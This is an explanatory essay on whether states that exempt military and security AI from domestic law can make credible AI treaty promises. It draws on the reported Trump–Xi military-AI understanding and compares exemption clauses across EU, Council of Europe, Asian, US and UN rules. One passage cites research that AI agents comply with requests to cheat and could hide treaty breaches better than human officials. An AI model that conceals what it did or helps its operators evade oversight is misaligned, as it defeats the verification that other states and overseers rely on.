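# Can governments that exempt their own AI make credible international AI agreements?

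## Why a state's own use of AI bears on its promises

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments make promises to each other about how they, and the companies and agencies under their authority, will build or use AI systems. Some promises cover private firms, which a government can regulate by ordinary law. Others cover what armies and intelligence services do. Most AI laws exempt military and national security uses, so a government that promises restraint in those areas often has no domestic AI law requiring it to keep that promise. AI governance researchers disagree about whether other governments can believe such a promise even so.

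### The Shenzhen understanding

A promise of this sort came out of a meeting between US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping on November 19, 2026. They talked for an hour on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit, their third meeting that year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an understanding that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

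These promises differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include choosing targets, routing supplies and defending networks against hackers, while a rule about launching major operations would leave out most of what an army does in a day. It is also unclear what counts as involvement. An officer who approves each strike is involved, but so, in a weaker sense, is an officer who switched the system on that morning.

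China's account is narrower. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency's report on the meeting, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military uses. It also attributes the statement on AI to Xi, but describes a planned programme for the wider relationship as something "the two sides agreed". The military understanding therefore rests on an American official's description of it, although its omission from a same-day summary does not amount to a denial.

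Trump described the talks even more loosely. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and he spoke against strong regulation of SI the same day. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that eight weeks earlier, before a summit in Washington, he expected no moves toward guardrails and wanted to leave the subject where it was.

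Neither Bessent, in the Reuters report, nor Xinhua pointed to a written text of the understanding, a definition of its terms or a way to check it. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States did issue a declaration in Shenzhen, which a reporter raised at a press conference held by China's Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). But Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi alone and did not mention the declaration.

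At the September summit, the two governments published matching statements on AI, which they have not done for the limit on military AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for SI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both this text and the statement from China's State Council, which is almost the same but has "AI" in place of "SI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Each side is therefore on record as having agreed to talk and to warn.

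The incident channel would do little to fill the gap. Bessent said in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that it is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. Even with those details settled, each side would still choose what to report. The channel might stop an accident from turning into a war, but it could not show either government whether an officer on the other side had taken part in a decision.

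### Commitments and the power to make them

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define a commitment as a pledge to take or not take some future action, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the pledging state will uphold. In game theory, adversaries have reason to believe a promise if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. For treaties, a credible commitment is therefore a promise that others expect a state to keep because the state would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

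A commitment problem arises when both sides would benefit from a promise that held, but both can foresee that one of them will later have reason to break it. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell on how a shift in power can make bargaining collapse into conflict even between states with complete information about each other. The problem can arise without anyone lying, so sincerity does little to solve it. Xi may accept that Trump means what Bessent reported and still doubt that a later president, or a commander facing a faster opponent, will wait for a human decision.

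One remedy is self-binding, in which a state adopts limits on its own conduct that would be hard or damaging for it to undo. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the ability to bind oneself as a source of bargaining power. A house buyer who is free to pay more will face pressure to pay more. If the buyer first makes a large, recorded bet with a third party never to go above a certain price, and shows the seller the bet, the pressure won't work, because a higher price plus the lost bet would cost the buyer more than the house is worth.

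Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. One of a corporation's legal privileges is the "right" to be sued. No firm wants to be sued, but one that cannot be will struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because its partners have no way to penalize it for breaking a promise.

A government has more difficulty binding itself than a corporation does, because it writes the rules that bind it and can often rewrite them. A memo that a minister can withdraw next week hardly binds the government. A statute that courts enforce and only a legislature can repeal is more binding, but its reach depends on whether it has an exemption clause, a provision that places certain users or uses outside a law or treaty. The exemptions discussed here mainly cover military and national security uses, though their wording varies. With such a clause, a state can pass a demanding AI law and still let its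 defence ministry do what the law forbids everyone else to do.

Other states then have to find out what happens inside the exempt agency. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying, for instance by inspecting a site or counting equipment. Self-binding and verification can support each other, but either can exist without the other. A government may follow its own rules in secret, and a foreign inspector may have good access to a programme that no domestic law restricts.

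### A test of credibility

A simple inequality connects these ideas. Let *q* be the chance that someone able to impose a cost detects a breach, *c* the cost to the promiser if that happens, and *g* the gain from the breach. A promise is credible when

*q* × *c* > *g*

The left side is the expected loss from breaking the promise. Patell and Guest state a related condition for public pledges, that the loss from a breach must exceed the gain that even a highly aggressive government would see in it. Otherwise, such a government could feign restraint until it had an advantage and then break its word. Including *q* allows for the possibility that nobody notices the breach. All the quantities are estimates, and credibility depends on the other side's estimates. A state that would never cheat can therefore still lack credibility if a rival thinks cheating would be easy and profitable.

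Suppose a government has promised not to run a certain kind of AI system. To use illustrative numbers, a breach would bring it a gain of 4, and discovery would bring a loss of 10. In an agency that the law covers, the chance of discovery is 0.5, so the expected loss is 5. That is more than the gain, and the government keeps its promise. If it can move the work to an exempt agency, where secrecy cuts the chance of discovery to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 1 and the government breaks its promise, even though the law, the penalty and the gain from a breach are unchanged.

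| Situation | *q* | *c* | *g* | *q* × *c* | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work stays in an agency that the law covers | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Work moves to an exempt agency | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Exempt agency, penalty doubled | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Exempt agency, some inspection | 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | No |
| Exempt agency, penalty doubled and some inspection | 0.25 | 20 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
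| Exempt agency, some inspection and a smaller gain | 0.25 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |

The basic reason a state's own use of AI bears on its promises is that a government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was easiest. An outsider therefore has to judge the promise by the least guarded way to break it. Compliance by every agency under the law is little evidence of how an exempt agency behaves. This argument assumes that the government could move the restricted work to an exempt agency. If a promise covers only things that exempt agencies cannot do, the exemption does not affect its credibility.

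Domestic law mainly raises *c*, by adding court orders, dismissals and public scandal to whatever foreign governments would do in response. It can also raise *q* if it creates auditors or protects officials who report breaches. Inspection mainly raises *q*. Because the expected penalty is *c* times *q*, a heavier penalty adds little deterrence where detection is unlikely. Doubling *c* adds 5 to the expected penalty in the covered agency but only 1 in the exempt one. If *q* stayed at 0.1, *c* would have to exceed 40 for the promise to hold again.

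Reciprocal limits can lower *g*, the gain from breaking a promise. Part of that gain is insurance against a rival that may be cheating too, and the insurance is less valuable when the rival is under an equal limit. But a state that cheats alone may also win a bigger lead over a rival that keeps to the rules. Whether reciprocity lowers the total gain depends on whether fear of falling behind is a stronger motive than hope of getting ahead.

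The terms can also change after a state has made its promise. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which the losses from breaking a promise look large today but may be small compared with what a state could gain once AI has made it much more powerful. In the illustration, if *g* rose from 4 to 6, the promise would fail even in the agency that the law covers. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which the decision-makers or their aims change over time. A law that outlasts a change of government helps more with the type shift problem than with the power shift problem.

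Their argument also gives some reason for hope. Rivals are usually unsure whether a state will gain such power and whether it would abuse it, so some added reassurance may be enough to keep them from drastic action. The inequality gives a yes-or-no answer, but governments trust each other to varying degrees, so a promise that narrowly fails the test may still be worth having.

The Shenzhen understanding scores low on two of the three terms. The two governments have not agreed on what "major" or "involved" means, so one accused of a breach could dispute that it had occurred, which keeps *c* low. They also have no means of checking, so *q* is low. The understanding can therefore be credible only if *g* is small. Bessent came close to arguing this when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", even though Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced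 AI chips that same week. The argument is plausible for the decision to start a major operation, since it is hard to see what either government would gain by letting software begin a war. It is weaker for the broad version of the promise, because waiting for a human in air defence or cyber operations can take time that a commander does not have, and a government could be strongly tempted to leave the human out.

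There are three competing views on what makes a state's international promises about AI credible. The first, the precondition claim, is that a state must bind its own use of AI before others can believe what it promises abroad. Defenders of separate military rules reply that armed forces can stay outside general AI law as long as they have adequate rules of their own. The third view is that a state's domestic rules matter little, and that only limits rivals jointly accept and can verify are credible.

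## Which government uses AI laws and treaties leave out

A government weighing another's promise first has to know what the other's AI law leaves out. Exemption clauses concern national defence, national security and policing. National defence is the work of the armed forces, from weapons to supply lines. National security, where a law lists it separately, is mostly the work of intelligence agencies, such as spying and counter-terrorism. Policing is the prevention and investigation of crime. Lawmakers usually exempt defence and national security entirely but still apply the law to the police, with lighter duties.

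Some of these areas matter more to other states than others. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, like the one Bessent described, falls under defence. A promise not to let AI systems break into foreign power grids could fall under defence or intelligence. Police use of face recognition can do serious harm at home, but it rarely threatens a rival, so lighter rules for police weaken few international promises.

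### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, from the law's preamble, confirms that the exemption applies to both public and private entities, and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military uses.

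Two other parts of the Act's article widen the exclusion, according to *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes* (Jurić, 2024). One preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. The other covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for the excluded purposes. An army could therefore buy target analysis from a system running abroad without bringing that system under the Act.

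In practice, the exemption depends mostly on the word "exclusively", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it applies. If a company builds a face recognition system and sells it only to an intelligence agency, the Act does not cover the system. If the company also offers it to the police, the system becomes dual-use, and the company has to make it comply. If the agency buys the only copy and lends it to the police for a month, the Act covers the police use, and the police have to check that the system complies before switching it on. In all these cases, the agency's own use for national security remains exempt, even if the Act covers the product.

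The exclusion applies to the Act's bans as well as its paperwork requirements. The Act therefore does not stop an intelligence agency from scoring people on their social behaviour or building face databases by scraping images from the internet, two of the banned practices that Jurić says could be useful to a security service.

Member states initially decide what their essential security interests are, but their decision is not final. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. The Commission's guidelines repeat this definition and exclude road safety and the running of the courts from it. They also cite the Court's ruling that a state cannot escape EU law merely by labelling a measure as national security. The guidelines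 are not binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The border between national security and ordinary policing is harder to find. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou compares the EU's definitions of national and public security in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) and finds that they refer to much the same interests and threats. The EU's Court of Justice separates them by how serious and specific a threat is. A judge may be able to apply that test to a terrorist plot after the fact, but a company has to decide which rules its product must meet before anyone has used it.

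The Act does cover police forces, as well as Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. They may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and according to the Commission's guidelines they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In other areas, the Act gives them lighter duties. Jurić reports that negotiators accepted the argument that a public register of certain police systems would reveal the police's capabilities to criminals and hostile states. Statewatch's *Cop out* warns that AI can lend a "veneer of technical objectivity" to police work that already discriminates. This is a good reason to worry about the lighter duties, but it has little bearing on promises between states.

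### The dispute over private contractors

The AI Act treats a private company working for an intelligence agency the same way as the agency. Vogiatzoglou argues that this conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court's October 2020 judgment on national rules that made telephone and internet companies retain customers' data or process it for security purposes.

Under the Court's case law, EU data protection law does not apply when a state agency collects and processes data entirely by itself, but it does apply to a private company that the state compels to do part of the work. The Court can then also review the national rules that compel the company. Vogiatzoglou therefore reads the national security exception as covering only purely governmental activity. Member states tried to extend the exception to private companies in a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, and then succeeded with nearly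 the same wording in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou regards the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation like the Act.

Whether there is a conflict depends on the Court's reasoning. Jurić explains that part of this reasoning came from the wording of the privacy directive in that case. One article of the directive excluded state security, while another let member states restrict people's rights to protect national security. The second would have been pointless if the first had already excluded everything related to national security. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar pair of provisions. But the AI Act's exclusion expressly mentions the type of entity, which leaves the Court less room to infer that lawmakers meant to keep companies within the law's scope.

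*La Quadrature du Net* establishes that EU law can reach companies that work for security agencies, but it doesn't obviously follow that every EU law must. On this reading, lawmakers were free to leave contractors out of the AI Act and chose to do so. Vogiatzoglou's objection is stronger if the exclusion depends on a claim that such work lies outside the EU's powers, because the Court has already rejected a broad version of that claim.

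Jurić thinks the Court may well have to decide the question and could read the exclusion narrowly, as it has done in other areas, but also points to the strong consensus among the Act's drafters that it should not apply to national security, with or without private help. For now the exclusion stands as written, and the Commission's guidelines apply it to contractors, such as a private operator that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency.

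A ruling for Vogiatzoglou's side would bring contractors under the Act, but not agencies that build and run their own systems. Governments would then have a reason to bring sensitive work in-house, where outsiders may find it even harder to see.

Government systems exempt from AI laws are still subject to other laws. When a company collects or holds the personal data involved, the GDPR can require a legal basis for using it, give people a right to see it and let a data protection authority supervise, although member states may restrict some of these protections. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, has no general exclusion for national security. When someone complains of surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights considers whether the state interfered with a right and, if so, whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim and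 was necessary in a democratic society. People can seldom prove that a secret service watched them, so the court sometimes hears a case without that proof.

Jurić expects both bodies of law to be effective. They may be effective for individuals, but a rival government would get less from them. A privacy case could reveal that an agency had wrongly flagged a traveller, but it would be unlikely to show how much autonomy an air-defence system has to fire, or whether the army was training a model that its government had promised not to build.

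### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3 treats defence and national security differently. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions.

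Jurić notes that a government could therefore choose to bind its intelligence agencies under the convention, but finds it unrealistic to expect many to do so. The convention offers no such option for defence, for a reason that has little to do with AI. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) attributes the wording to its founding statute, which excludes national defence from its remit. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what these governments would accept in a treaty on military AI, which they would have to negotiate elsewhere.

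The national security exclusion applies to any type of entity that does the work, including contractors. The rules still apply to dual-use systems when someone intends them for other purposes, and to regular police work when national security is not at stake. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the exclusion a blanket exemption, but omits the word "security" when quoting it as covering "national interests", which makes it look broader than it is. A state could not use the exclusion to exempt an AI project that served only its trade interests.

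Each party judges for itself whether a use of AI counts as national security, which the convention does not define. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article on the treaty, points out that the usual rules of treaty interpretation apply, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words. Those rules give another party grounds to object, but no judge has to rule on the objection, because the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.

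The convention requires every party to set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and to report to the other parties within two years of joining. But these duties cover only the obligations that a party has under the convention. A government that leaves out its intelligence agencies need not report on them, so the other parties may not learn how much is excluded.

A third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It applies to companies as well as governments, and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. In an international agreement on very powerful AI, this exclusion could matter as much as the military one, because a government might worry most about a rival's model before its release.

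The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members including the United Kingdom and Ukraine, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The convention takes effect at least three months after the last required ratification, so even if all the missing ones arrived in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

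China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. It took no part in the negotiations, and under Article 31 it could join only after the convention enters into force, at the invitation of the Council of Europe and with the unanimous consent of the parties. The EU, the first to ratify, is an unusual test of whether states will bind themselves, because it has no army of its own and its member states keep responsibility for national security.

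### National rules in Asia and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to the European model. It excludes AI that is developed and used only for national defence or national security and that a presidential decree specifies. The exclusion applies to the system, so it also covers a contractor that builds one. The executive decides what the decree specifies, and its own agencies benefit, although outsiders can learn more from a published decree than from case-by-case decisions. The Act does not exempt police work in the same way. Its list of "high-impact" uses, which carry extra duties, includes analysing biometric data for criminal investigations.

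Exempt AI systems in South Korea are still subject to the constitution and other statutes, but these laws can have gaps too. The country's privacy law, for example, has a separate exception for personal information that agencies collect for national security analysis. In Europe, privacy law partly covers what AI law leaves out, but that isn't necessarily true in South Korea.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no exemption for defence or intelligence, but it hardly needs one because it places very few limits on anybody. The Act calls on companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties, and it directs the government to promote AI, including in its own offices. It also describes AI as important for national security. Counting exemption clauses would misleadingly make Japan look stricter than South Korea.

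China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, and they wouldn't cover an army or intelligence service using a model internally. The regulators who apply the measures decide what counts as a service to the public. China's data and privacy laws still apply, and the privacy law has specific provisions for state bodies.

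China has not yet enacted its planned general AI law, so there is no final exemption clause to compare. Its earlier laws give some idea of what to expect. The Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Cybersecurity Law does much the same for military networks. If the AI law follows this pattern, the military will write its own AI rules.

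The main US federal rules on government use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use, assessing its effects and providing human oversight. It covers federal law enforcement, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual precautions with a written justification.

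The memorandum does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. A federal statute defines these as systems that involve intelligence work, codebreaking related to national security, or the command of military forces or weapons, and other systems that are critical to military or intelligence missions. Systems that handle classified information also qualify, but other routine administrative systems do not, so an AI tool for the Pentagon's payroll can fall under the civilian rules. The definition also covers systems that a contractor runs for an agency. Agencies apply the definition to their own systems. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and separate executive rules still apply to the systems they exempt.

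Even for civilian agencies, the memorandum is a fairly weak constraint on the government. It replaced one that OMB issued about a year earlier under President Joe Biden, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress.

For the two governments that met in Shenzhen, these AI rules add almost nothing to the promise about military decisions. The American memorandum excludes systems used to command forces, and the Chinese measures cover only services for the public.

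### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments, both on AI. Its Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". The limit is in the preamble, and the resolution neither defines "military" nor mentions intelligence agencies or the police. It also names nobody to settle borderline cases. In practice the panel would have to decide what it can study, and the co-chairs of each dialogue, who choose its main topics, would have to decide what governments can discuss.

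This exclusion differs from the others because the resolution places no limits on how states use AI. The panel writes one main report a year, which may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, and the dialogue lasts up to two days. The exclusion leaves governments without a shared source of evidence on military AI or a place to discuss it. The dialogue's agenda includes "robust human oversight" of AI systems, but not what human involvement in a military operation would mean, which Trump and Xi left open. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms at a review in its eighty-second session, which begins in 2027.

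### The clauses compared

| Instrument | What it leaves out | Do contractors share the exclusion? | Who decides that a use qualifies? | What law still applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Yes, though scholars dispute whether this fits EU case law | Member states, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | Human rights law, international law and, at least where companies handle personal data, data protection law |
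| Council of Europe convention | National defence; also national security, if a party so chooses | Yes for national security; the text is silent for defence | Each party, with disputes left to negotiation | International law, including human rights treaties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used only for defence or national security, as specified by decree | Yes | The executive, by presidential decree | The constitution and other statutes, some with their own exceptions |
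| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Nothing, but it sets few limits | No exclusion to share | No decision needed | Other Japanese law |
| China's generative AI measures | Any system not offered to the public | Yes, as do companies with no government work | The regulators | Data and privacy laws, with separate rules for military data |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | National security systems | Yes | The agency concerned, under a statutory definition | The Constitution, surveillance statutes and separate executive rules |
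| UN resolution 79/325 | The military domain | Not stated | Nobody named | Not affected, since the resolution sets no rules for using AI |

### Do governments bind companies and spare themselves?

AI laws and treaties largely exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies. They do apply to much of the rest of the state, and in several places the law is stricter with public bodies than with companies. The common criticism that governments regulate everyone except themselves is therefore too broad.

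The Council of Europe convention is the clearest case of an AI treaty that binds public authorities more strictly than companies. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other companies, but can do so either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may include voluntary ones. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris criticises this arrangement for leaving the law unclear when so much AI development happens in the private sector, which is nearly the opposite of complaining that states exempt themselves.

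So far, only the EU has ratified the convention. It chose to apply the convention's principles to companies, and will do so through the AI Act. The Act excludes military and national security work, so the EU's implementation of the convention will too.

The American memorandum is also stricter with the state than with private companies. It sets rules for how civilian agencies test and oversee high-impact AI, but it binds developers only indirectly, through the terms on which agencies buy from them. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has no duties under it. Even the AI Act bans live face recognition in public places only when it is used for law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to other rules, but not to that ban. The Act also covers ordinary public administration, and the Commission's guidelines give the example of an authority that builds its own system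 to predict benefit fraud.

Most of these clauses exempt AI according to its purpose. A welfare office has to follow the rules even though it is part of the state, while a private company that builds a system solely for an intelligence agency does not have to follow them for that system. A government that wanted to break a promise could therefore give the restricted work to a contractor instead of an exempt agency. The contractor's civilian business would remain under the ordinary rules and may look entirely compliant. Repealing the exemption only for defence ministries would leave that route open.

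The clauses also tend to let a government with a stake in the outcome decide first what qualifies for an exemption. In the EU, a court can eventually overrule that decision. Under the convention, another party can complain and negotiate. In the United States, an agency applies the statutory definition to its own systems, and its decisions are often classified. A foreign government can therefore learn from these laws which purposes are exempt, but usually not which projects governments have exempted.

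## The case that states must bind themselves first

Defenders of the precondition claim want a state to bind itself first because other governments usually can't see which projects it has exempted from its AI laws. The claim has three versions, which differ in how much they rule out.

### Three versions of the claim

The strict version of the argument is that no international promise about AI is credible unless the state making it has already bound its own use of AI at home. If a government exempted its army, other states could not believe any promise it made about AI, even one about how private companies test chatbots. This version is a reconstruction, and no author appears to defend it outright.

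On the moderate version, a promise is credible only for the uses that the state's domestic rules cover. An EU member state could credibly promise limits on software that screens job applicants, which the AI Act regulates, but it would need some other domestic rule to do the same for targeting software.

The weak version of the argument is that other states are more likely to believe a government that has domestic limits on its own AI, but might believe one that doesn't.

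*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), comes closest to the strict version. It argues that even a state that meant to keep a treaty "would struggle to prove this to counterparties" unless it could guarantee how its own agents would behave. But it adds that states could still make treaties, because they would still fear for their reputations and expect others to retaliate. Its remedy is for states to build agents that follow orders unless those orders would breach a particular treaty, so the treaty's text, not a domestic law, would have to come first.

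*Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on the same problem, also stops short of the strict version. It argues that if one party can't show that its agents will comply, others will be "very reluctant" to make an agreement with it. Both works fit the moderate version better, although neither uses those terms. A guarantee about a state's AI agents makes the state's promises more credible only where it uses those agents.

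Analysts of military AI diplomacy mostly hold the weak version. *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, 2024) urges the EU to build its own framework for military and dual-use AI as one way to lead on global norms. A House of Lords committee wanted the British government to "lead by example" (UK Parliament, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*). The committee also asked for an official definition of autonomous weapons, which *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023) presents as a way for Britain to take a full part in international talks. Without a definition, it is hard to tell what a promise forbids, as with the word "involved" in the Shenzhen understanding, though a definition alone doesn't limit anything. The Ministry of Defence had told the committee in written evidence that too narrow a definition could soon become outdated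 and hinder Britain's part in the international talks.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks also expects domestic rules to come first, but for a different reason. *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* predicts that states will develop most norms for national security AI at home in the near term because binding international agreements are so hard to reach. Deeks is forecasting timing, not making domestic rules a condition of credibility.

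### What rivals fear

The most direct argument for the precondition claim has three premises:

1. Governments control some of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as choosing military targets and attacking power grids.
2. Rivals want an agreement mainly for protection from those uses.
3. A promise that leaves those uses out gives no such protection.

So a promise covering only civilian AI is worth little to a rival. But this conclusion concerns what a treaty should cover, and a state could accept it without passing a domestic law first.

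Some campaigners against autonomous weapons take that position. In *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, written while both were still being negotiated, Fanucci and Connolly opposed blanket exemptions for military and national security AI. They also thought differing national rules "would not be effective", because countries' defence policies depend on each other and on what the United States, China and Russia do. They wanted common minimum safeguards, and Connolly's organisation, Stop Killer Robots, was calling for new international law on autonomous weapons straight away.

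The precondition claim depends on a further premise, that a state can't assure others of its agencies' compliance until it has bound them. *Law-Following AI 3* offers a reason to accept this premise. States act only through their agents, so a state's promise is only as reliable as its agents' willingness to carry it out. Human agents provide some protection against cheating even where no law forbids it, because some will refuse an order they find immoral, some will leak it, and some will worry about sanctions or future prosecution.

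An AI agent built only to be loyal would have none of these reasons to hold back, as *Treaty-Following AI* points out, and it might be better at hiding what it did. The article cites research in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more than people did. Other governments may also be unable to tell whether officials ordered a breach or an agent committed it on its own, and may assume the worst.

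In the earlier inequality, leaks raise *q*, the chance of detection, and the threat of personal punishment raises *c*, the cost of a breach. If an exempt agency replaces officials with AI agents, both could fall, and the exemption would then damage the state's credibility more than it did before. This is the best argument for the moderate version, but it supports binding the agents themselves. A rival would still need a way to confirm that the state is using the agents it has bound.

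### Refusing a rule at home

A government loses little by banning itself from something it never intends to do. If it refuses such a ban, it probably values the freedom to do it, so rivals should assume that *g*, its gain from a breach, is large.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, looks like a case of this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then cut the company off from government contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk, as Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports.

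Eight months later, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in all military decisions. A Chinese official could fairly ask why the Pentagon had tried so hard to remove a similar limit. The Pentagon may have objected to a supplier setting military policy, whatever the policy was. Its own directive on autonomous weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Governments that resist limits at home have also resisted them abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) links threats to withdraw from international AI agreements with the dismissal of AI safeguards as a danger to "American technological leadership". In February 2026, the United States and China both refused to sign even a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, warns that if the leading powers won't "bind themselves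 to common limits", power politics may shape the rules more than shared principles do. Pearson is discussing limits that states adopt together, so the warning does little to show that each state must first act alone.

A government's refusal to accept a domestic limit on its own AI is weaker evidence that it intends to cheat if honest governments often refuse too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a government intends to cheat, and that 90% of governments that intend to cheat would refuse the limit. If 30% of honest governments would also refuse, a refusal raises the rival's estimate to 75%. If 80% of honest governments would refuse, the estimate rises only to 53%.

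For ordinary exemption clauses, the second case is probably closer to the truth. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and probably not all of these governments are planning to cheat. Some may simply fear being the only one bound. A government that fights a specific limit in public, as the Pentagon did, reveals more about its intentions than a government that keeps a standard clause.

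Secrecy makes the inference even harder. According to the same study, the rules for exempt uses are often unpublished, and outsiders can't distinguish an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. A government with strict but secret rules for its army will therefore get no credit for them abroad, so at least some of its self-binding has to be public if it is to reassure anyone.

### Treaties that rely on domestic law

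A treaty binds states, but officials, company managers and soldiers have to carry it out. Inspections, for example, may require domestic laws that give inspectors the right to enter a building and oblige the people inside to let them in. Without such laws, a state may be unable to keep its promise even if it wants to.

The United States ran into this problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms and provides for inspections. The treaty took effect in April 1997, days after the Senate approved it, but Congress did not pass the law needed to carry it out until October 1998. The bill failed in 1997 because the House added an extra provision just before the recess and the Senate did not vote on it. U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* lists the law's main contents, including authority for inspections, procedures, warrants and prohibited acts.

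Even then, the government did not declare its chemical industry sites until May 2000, three years late. Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, blames the delayed legislation and a dispute over which agency would lead. Inspectors could not make routine visits to American chemical companies in the meantime, so European companies bore most of the burden of inspection. In 1999 European states refused further inspections until the United States complied. Iran, which was also late, could use the American delay as an excuse.

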